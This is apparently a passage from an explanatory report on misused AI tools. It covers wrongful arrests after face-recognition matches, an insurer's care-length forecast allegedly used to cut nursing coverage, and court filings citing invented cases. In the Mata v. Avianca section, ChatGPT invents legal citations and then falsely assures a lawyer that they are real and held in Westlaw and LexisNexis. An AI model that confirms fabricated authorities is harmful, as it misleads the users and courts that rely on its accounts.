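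### Wrongful arrests reported in 2025 and 2026

Police are known to have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after false face recognition matches, double the eight that the Post counted in January 2025. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, listed 14 such arrests by US police in the spring of 2026. It did not include the arrest of a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, whom police accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online, which Payne (2026) described in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. It also left out Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Florence over a fraudulent cheque.

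A seventeenth case counts only if the definition includes arrests that followed a correct match. The Post's eight cases included Jason Vernau, who spent three days in custody in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had given the police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. The ACLU's list, which covers erroneous matches, does not include him.

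In many of these cases, a basic check would have cast doubt on the match:

| Person | Arrest | What pointed away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, on warrants from Maryland | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Kentucky, 2024 | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from the crime |
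| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, on a warrant from North Dakota | She lived far from where the crime took place |

Kimberlee Williams and Lipps each spent six months in jail, and Lipps is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Dillon's account also comes from a lawsuit. CBS News calls him Richard and dates his arrest to 2023. His complaint alleges that the police searched licence plate records that indicated his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime, and that they left this out of their warrant application.

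The true number is unknown and probably higher. According to the Post, only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police to disclose their use of face recognition, so defendants in the other states may never learn how they became suspects. Cases also take years to surface. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021 but became the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list only in 2026.

Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest in Reno, Nevada, which followed a face recognition match. His complaint says the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest needed corroboration beyond the match and had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

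A federal court has begun to treat the police's own rule as a constitutional requirement. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's suit against a Florence detective proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied the detective *qualified immunity*, a defence that shields officials unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened. The ruling means that an officer who ignores the limits on a match may have to answer for it personally, as well as under department policy.

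### The Detroit settlement

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 and change its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city's 2019 policy had already treated a face recognition match as only a lead and barred police from making an arrest on that basis alone. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. In the known Detroit cases, police had included the matched person in a line-up, so they could argue that the match was not their sole basis for the arrest.

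The new rules close that gap. They appear in the agreement attached to US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- **Arrests:** a match and a line-up identification together are not enough. The police need further independent and reliable evidence, and two supervisors must approve a warrant request.
- **Line-ups:** detectives need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold one. They may not use the photograph that the software matched or tell the witness about the search. The witness sees one photograph at a time and states how confident they are.
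- **Searches:** officers may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and certain home invasions. Examiners must reject poor images, and two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead.
- **Disclosure:** prosecutors receive a report on the quality of the probe image and on any other photographs of the same person in the database.
- **Enforcement:** the department must train its officers and audit earlier cases back to 2017. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

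Several of these rules address specific failures in the Williams case. Under the disclosure rule, for example, a prosecutor would have learned that the state had a newer photograph of Williams. The notice on each match report has also improved. It now gives detectives a reason for the warning by explaining that any result will "always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database.

Detroit's police now use face recognition much less. They submitted 115 search requests in 2020, and ran 28 searches in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the stricter policy. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no violations of the policy that year.

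The ACLU's list includes no arrest by Detroit's police after Woodruff's. That is encouraging, but they run so few searches that few wrongful arrests would be expected even under the old rules. The list therefore can't show whether each search has become safer or officers are just searching less because of the paperwork. The department reports on its own compliance. It has finished the audit of earlier cases but had given BridgeDetroit no summary of the findings by April 2026, and it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions the technology has led to. Local forces elsewhere in Michigan can still request searches from the state police without being bound by Detroit's agreement.

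### The police case for the technology

The strongest argument for face recognition is that it can supply a name when the police have none. Federal investigators used it, along with phone location data and social media posts, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Their investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. The Capitol cases therefore support using a match as a lead, though it is unclear from the total how many convictions began with one.

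If courts throw out searches based on a match, they may lose evidence of serious crimes, as a murder case in Cleveland shows. The police used face recognition to identify a Mr Tolbert as a suspect, then obtained a warrant to search his home without telling the judge how they had found him. They charged him with murder after discovering evidence there. A trial judge excluded the evidence, but in September 2025 an appeal court reversed that decision and told the judge to determine whether the police had made false statements and whether the rest of their application justified the search, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. If he is guilty, the match helped the police find the killer, and they put the case at risk by concealing it.

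The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would leave examiners comparing photographs by hand, which would be slower and more expensive. Defenders of face recognition can also point out that 16 known wrongful arrests are few if thousands of departments search regularly. But neither side can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches lead to an arrest, or how many innocent people plead guilty or never learn that a match was involved.

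The figures most favourable to the police come from accuracy tests. The Post reports that the software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these systems, found in 2019 that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that, in more recent results, most algorithms still make more errors with people of colour, women and the elderly, but the most accurate ones show very small differences between groups.

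Even when tests show only a small difference in a face recognition algorithm's accuracy between groups, its mistakes can still fall more heavily on one group when police use it. All nine of the Detroit police's searches in 2025 were for a Black person, so any mistakes would probably have fallen on Black people even if the software had been equally accurate for every group. A department may also be using an older or less accurate algorithm than the best one tested.

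The tests leave out much of what happens in a police search. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences did not use images from surveillance cameras. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the technology as the police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. A realistic test would measure the officer's choice as well as the software's ranking, and include searches where the culprit is not in the database.

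Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* concludes from the Post's findings that the police are at fault. Vernau's arrest supports that view, since perfect software would still have led the police to him. But better software will not necessarily make officers more careful. If the error rate in the earlier example fell tenfold, a search would return one wrong candidate on average instead of ten. When the culprit was missing from the database, a detective would often see a single name and have less reason to doubt it than if it were one of ten.

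## A nursing-care forecast allegedly used to end payment

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurance company UnitedHealth Group, which describes the estimate as a planning guide. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the company used it to decide when to stop paying, much as some police forces treated a "lead only" face match as grounds for arrest.

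The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer makes more money when it spends less on care. The dispute concerns stays in skilled nursing facilities, where people recovering from events such as a fall or a stroke get daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. When an insurer stops paying, the patient has to leave or pay the bill.

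### What the forecast is for

The software uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then uses their records to predict the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024).

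In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the forecast helps staff prepare for a discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. By its account, about 1,500 care coordinators, all nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals, review ongoing stays. They can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, and only they can end coverage. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News, for *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

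But coordinators also use the forecast to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast affects when a patient's coverage comes into question. A review is not a denial, but a patient forecast to stay 16 days is likely to be reviewed sooner than one forecast to stay 30.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A forecast cannot show whether a patient meets these conditions, because it describes how long other people stayed.

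At least one naviHealth doctor cited the forecast anyway. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records about a patient named Walter, whose forecast was 16.6 days. Two days before her payment was denied, a medical director referred to that number in asserting that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) appears to describe the same case, and in it the patient's lawyer says the denial came on her 17th day. Walter's case contradicts the claim that doctors do not rely on the tool, but it is a single case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and she had a different insurer.

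### Why an accurate forecast makes a bad limit

Suppose the forecast is the median stay of similar patients, and for one group of 100 people it is 17 days. About 50 of them need longer. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, those patients lose care they need, even though the forecast was right about the group. Matching each patient to more similar patients would reduce the number of days they lose, but about half would still need more time than the median.

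The losses can be large because some recoveries take far longer than most. If five patients need 10, 14, 17, 25 and 44 days of care, the median is 17 days and the mean is 22. A limit of 17 days would leave one patient 8 days short and another 27 days short, which together is nearly a third of all the care the group needed. A limit set at the mean would still cut both stays short.

Using the forecast as a limit would also make it look more accurate than it is. Patients tend to leave when payment ends, so their recorded stays would be close to the forecast however long they needed care. If the forecast were a mean and these shortened stays went into the database, later forecasts would fall. In the example, a 22-day limit would turn the five stays into 10, 14, 17, 22 and 22 days, and the next forecast would be 17 days.

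### How a staff target could turn advice into a rule

According to STAT's Online Journalism Awards summary of its investigation *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who strayed from the projections risked dismissal. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours.

The target applied to stays overall, so a short stay could offset a long one. Whether staff could meet it without cutting care depends on what kind of average the forecast is. If it is a median and a coordinator approves everything the five patients need, their stays will average 22 days against a forecast of 17. To meet the target, she would have to cut about 24 days of care in total across the five patients.

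If the forecast is a mean, the company could meet the target honestly, because long and short stays would balance out over thousands of patients, but a single coordinator could not count on that. Suppose she has 20 patients with forecasts of 20 days, and their real needs typically differ from the forecast by 10 days in either direction. Her group's average will typically be off by about 2.2 days, or 11%, so she would exceed the 1% margin nearly half the time by chance alone.

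UnitedHealth argues that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. But coordinators do decide whether to approve more days or send the case to a doctor. A coordinator who is over her target has a reason to refer patients she would otherwise have approved. Denials could then rise even if doctors applied the same standard as before, because they would review more borderline cases. The company has agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Those documents would address an allegation that it paid doctors to refuse care, but not the allegation about coordinators' targets.

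If STAT's account is right, this case also differs from the earlier ones because the developer itself departed from the stated purpose. naviHealth developed the software and its own staff operate it, so it is both provider and deployer. By that account, it told outsiders that the forecast was a guide while telling employees to meet it. Clearer instructions to coordinators would not help much, since they would be following their employer's instruction to meet the forecast. The intended purpose is even harder to determine because naviHealth's website, as KFF Health News found, advertised the money that its services saved insurers.

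### What the Senate's figures show

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures on how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused *prior authorisation*, the approval a patient needs before the insurer will pay for care. Insurers do not have to publish these figures.

| Type of care requested | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
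| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three together | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same period, the refusal rate for all types of care combined rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Refusals for skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022.

These figures count people whom UnitedHealthcare would not admit to a facility, whereas the named plaintiffs in *Lokken* complain about reviews of stays that had already begun. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions. A company presentation from January 2022 suggests that the tool played some part, because it describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare replied that the presentation was wrong if it implied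 that the tool decided admissions. But UnitedHealth's 2026 filing states that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, yet refusals there rose by 28 and 30 percentage points. Something else was therefore making the insurer stricter, and it may have affected nursing facilities too. It may have been a separate automation model that a company committee tentatively approved in 2021. In tests, that model had sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the minutes, refusals increased because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed.

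The ninefold rise for nursing facilities is still proportionally much larger than the other increases, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare refused far more care after hospital stays, and some evidence that naviHealth's management contributed, but they cannot show what effect the forecast itself had.

### The 90% reversal claim

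The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth should have known how inaccurate its tool was, as Futurism reported when they sued. The figure most often quoted in support is an allegation that 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. This figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed, though people sometimes read it as a 90% error rate.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients or their healthcare providers appealed 18% of refusals to cover admission to skilled nursing facilities, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. Out of every 100 refusals, insurers reversed about 17 and upheld one, and nobody appealed the other 82. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share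 of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on how many of those 82 were wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. Some reversals may also be based on documents the insurer did not have at first. But someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal even a strong case.

Auditors can avoid this problem by checking a sample of refusals whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals in 2019, across many types of care, and found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved, according to the Senate subcommittee. Wrongful refusals were especially likely for care after a hospital stay, so the share there was probably higher. More than 90% of appealed refusals can therefore be overturned even when a much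 smaller share of all refusals is wrong, although even 13% means that insurers wrongly refused tens of thousands of people a year.

In the newer data, naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities and refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled their own. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict, since UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using it for admissions a year earlier.

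### The case in late 2026

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith go ahead. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

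The plaintiffs may therefore be able to win without proving that a forecast was wrong, but they have to show that the software in effect took the doctors' place. UnitedHealth can point to a physician's decision behind every denial, so the outcome may depend on whether those physicians used any judgment of their own.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on what it wanted nH Predict to achieve and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records could confirm or refute STAT's report of a 1% target. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so the public may never learn what kind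 of average the tool uses.

The two sides also dispute damages. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it is too late. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also reserved the right to argue that Medicare law bars every claim, that the plaintiffs had not completed the required appeals, and that they had sued the wrong party.

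No court has yet decided how naviHealth used the forecast. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Medicare's rules on algorithms

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules during this period. Since January 2024, an insurer may refuse to cover post-hospital care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. In a February 2024 memo, CMS said that AI could "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but that decisions about medical necessity had to rest on "the individual patient's circumstances". An insurer that ended payment solely because the predicted length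 of stay had passed would break this rule. The denials at issue in *Lokken* run from 2022 to March 2024, so most of that period came before the rule took effect.

The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a forecast from influencing the people who review cases. If a doctor has seen the forecast and writes individual reasons for a decision that matches it, an auditor would struggle to tell whether the forecast or those reasons persuaded the doctor. The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and make internal rules to protect reviewers' independence. CMS had already declined to make insurers tell healthcare providers which software was behind each decision, because it judged that the effort outweighed the benefit. A ban on staff targets tied to forecasts would be easier to enforce, because targets are recorded in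 performance reviews.

In mid-2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for figures on stays that insurers cut short, which the earlier studies lack. In a letter that Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they requested the number of notices ending coverage, the average stay before a notice, how many patients appealed and won, and how soon those patients received another notice. Matching each notice to the patient's forecast would test the plaintiffs' claim more directly than any admission figures. If the forecast worked as a limit, the notices should cluster around the predicted day. Some clustering would also occur if, as UnitedHealth says, coordinators use the forecast to schedule reviews, so the comparison would need to include how often those reviews ended in approval.

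## Court filings with citations invented by AI

An American lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for the legal authorities in it, so a human should have checked every case a brief cites. Nobody had done so in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case of its kind. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. One of them, Steven Schwartz, asked it for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. The brief they filed cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

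Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. According to an encyclopedia article, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ChatGPT also told him that the cases were in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main American legal databases, though a search would have found nothing. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them, and partly because Schwartz kept changing his account of when and why he had asked ChatGPT about them.

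### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by continuing a text in a likely way. It learns from the court papers in its training data that a citation contains two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. It can usually cite a famous case correctly, because the details recur many times in that data. On an obscure point, it may have learned the pattern but not the particular case, and it can still produce a citation from the pattern. For a question about suing an airline, a likely citation includes a passenger's surname, an airline and a federal court, as the invented citation to *Varghese* did.

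A model without a search tool doesn't look anything up, so asking it whether a case is real only makes it write more text, and "yes" is a likely reply if it has just cited the case. A model can also be more likely to invent a case when the user asks for a ruling that no court has made, because the only correct answer is that there is no such case, but the user has asked for one. The law firm Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* quotes an appeals court as reasoning that a lawyer whose only authority is imaginary should know that the argument has no merit. An invented case is a fair warning sign of a weak argument, but a model can also invent one when a real case would have supported the same point.

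Careful reading of a citation will not reveal that it was invented, because a citation only states where a case is published. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes a brief from before the chatbot era that placed *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of its series instead of volume 276, and neither number looks wrong. An invented citation can also lead to a real page. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same volume and page. Both also briefly loaded the full text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, because Castel had attached it to his order as a warning.

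### How many filings courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and he adds some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count therefore includes warnings as well as penalties, and it leaves out filings whose falsehoods nobody noticed.

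Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the others involved experts, judges or prosecutors. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. These figures do not show which group makes the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

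The worldwide total may now be growing more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions, and judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them. He does not think hallucinations are a major problem, given how few cases he has found.

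A much larger study partly supports him. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before chatbots. But that many human errors could hide a fair number of invented citations. At that rate, 600,000 of every 10 million citations would be defective, and adding 5,000 invented cases would raise that number by less than 1%. Invented cases also do different damage from human errors, since a reader can often find the real case behind a mistyped page number.

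### Who lost money in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

The largest American penalty in Charlotin's database as of October 2026 came from Joanne Couvrette's lawsuit against two of her brothers over a winery in Oregon. Her side's three briefs cited 15 cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources. The brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two fake cases in April 2025, and her side's next brief cited six more.

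Her side then filed amended briefs without the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". The ABA Journal quotes him describing the case as "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The figures below come from Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*.

| Who | What they lost |
|---|---|
| Stephen Brigandi, lead lawyer | $15,500 fine and $80,498.72 towards the opponents' legal fees |
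| Timothy Murphy, local lawyer | $14,205.66 towards the opponents' legal fees |
| Couvrette, the client | No fine, but the court dismissed her side's claims for good |
| The opponents | $94,704.38 in fees, if the lawyers do not pay them back |
| The court | The time it spent on the false citations and the sanctions |

The two lawyers owe $110,204.38 in total. Murphy had not written the briefs, but Judge Clarke held that local counsel must do more than sign them. Clarke could not fine Couvrette, because federal rules protect a represented client from paying for a lawyer's bad legal arguments. If her claims were strong, the dismissal may have cost her more than any fine. Clarke also cited evidence that she had probably used the AI herself. Brigandi, who was working for free, says he never used it.

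Opponents who win an award may not receive the money. Brigandi had not paid his fine by June 2026, and the plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case. In New York, lawyers who had exposed another attorney's false citations got the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

*Couvrette* is also far from typical. Among American cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. Invented citations can hurt a client's case even without a fine. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert witness whose report cited invented academic articles, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

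### Why fewer errors can mean less checking

A small error rate per citation can give a whole brief a large chance of containing a fake. Suppose each of 20 citations has an independent 2% chance of being invented. The chance that all 20 are real is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the brief has about a 33% chance of containing at least one fake.

Real errors are probably not independent. A model that can't produce a real case on one point may invent several, so fewer briefs would contain fake citations than if errors were independent, but some would contain many, as Couvrette's did.

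If the rate fell to 0.2%, the chance of a fake in the brief would drop to about 4%. But a lawyer who checked everything would then find an average of one invented case in every 25 briefs, instead of one in every two or three, and would start to see checking as wasted time. Suppose lawyers check 95% of citations when 2% are invented. Of every 1,000 citations, 20 are fake and one gets through. If the rate falls to 0.2% and lawyers then check only half, two are fake and one still gets through. These numbers are hypothetical, and no study cited here measures how much less lawyers check as the rate falls.

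Free chatbots had not reached such low rates when Liu and colleagues tested them. They gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing a fake if the errors were independent. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may explain why Charlotin's recent counts show a different trend from the test.

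### Tools that search real case law

Legal research products make up less because they first search a database of real decisions and then have the model write from the results. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include answers that misstate the law or misdescribe a source as well as invented cases, so they cannot be compared with GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% of citations. The products have also changed since then.

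Court records show that the newer products still fail, but not how often. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania lawyer received a $4,000 sanction over eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). In April a federal appeals court addressed errors by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI assistant, CoCounsel.

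The closest recent measurement is of a different task. Liu and colleagues planted false citations in old briefs, then gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and had it look for them.

| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| A real case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
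| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

A model that can search is therefore very good at detecting that a case is missing, but weaker at identifying what a real case stands for. If the same is true of legal research tools, their remaining errors will be harder for a busy lawyer to notice, because a search for the cited case will find it. The score for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering.

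### Whether this is unintended use

Drafting is an ordinary use of a general chatbot, and companies sell legal products for finding cases, so asking for a citation is usually within the intended purpose. Someone departs from that purpose by filing the answer unchecked, which fits what Li and colleagues call "improper use" and goes against OpenAI's warning about professional advice.

Users do not always know they are skipping a check, and some may not have chosen to use a chatbot for legal research at all. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed papers citing nonexistent authorities because one of them believed her legal AI platform was connected to Westlaw and verified its own citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. A British prosecutor apparently relied on an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the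 blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, and they may be unable to read the many court decisions that are behind paywalls. The provider could reasonably foresee that they would file what the chatbot wrote, and a warning to verify every citation does not give them a way to do so.

American courts have mostly avoided these distinctions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in June 2026 that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whether a person or a machine made up the case. This rule is sensible for lawyers, who have a duty to read what they cite, but it does not settle how responsible a provider is when its product appears to verify citations and does not.

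### What courts have tried

The programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the *Mata* story would teach lawyers to avoid the same mistake, but the number of cases then rose sharply despite publicity and fines. This is weak evidence that sanctions fail, since many more lawyers were using AI by 2025 and the number might have risen faster without sanctions.

Oregon's state appeals court has set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. Clarke applied these amounts in *Couvrette* but added the opponents' legal fees, because he thought lawyers might otherwise treat the fines as a cost of saving research time. Other courts have given lighter penalties to lawyers who admit an error quickly. Quick admissions save everyone time after a false citation reaches court, but the lighter penalties do little to prevent lawyers from filing one.

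Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to check for fake citations too. In at least two cases, judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch fakes because they have to answer the brief anyway and benefit from finding one.

Certification rules require filers to confirm that their citations are real. Florida's Supreme Court adopted one in May 2026 that covers both whether the authorities exist and whether the filing cites them accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but declined to adopt it, and the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single sanctioned firm. Such a rule mostly repeats a duty lawyers already have. It could do more for people representing themselves, because the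 guides that courts write for them do not mention invented citations, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Orders to disclose any use of AI have a weaker rationale. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most legal professionals already use general AI tools at work. Honest labels would therefore appear on a large share of filings and do little to help a judge decide which ones to check. Someone who copied a case from a search page might not realise there was anything to disclose. No comparison of similar courts with and without these rules is available, so it is unclear whether either kind reduces fake citations. The fall in Charlotin's count began before Florida changed its rule.

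Automatic checks have better evidence behind them, but it comes from a test rather than a working court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted errors in 1,107 of 4,499 citations, a far higher share than in real filings. When fakes are rare, even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones. A court clerk would have to work through all of them, while a lawyer who ran the same check before filing would have only a few to look up. The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking citations, but they cannot confirm a decision that exists only behind a paywall.

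## Whether instructions and warnings change what users do

In most of the cases so far, written instructions or warnings against the misuse existed before the harm occurred. Tesla's manual excluded roads like Card Sound Road, OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and the report that led police to Robert Williams carried a warning in capital letters that a match was not grounds for arrest. Long before chatbots existed, researchers were studying why people disregard such messages, mostly using labels, signs and manuals for ordinary products.

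### The stages a warning has to pass

Wogalter (2002) describes the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In this model, a warning passes from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label or a screen, to a person, who must notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to comply before it can change what they do. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) split noticing into two steps, because a warning has to attract someone's attention and then hold it while they take in the information.

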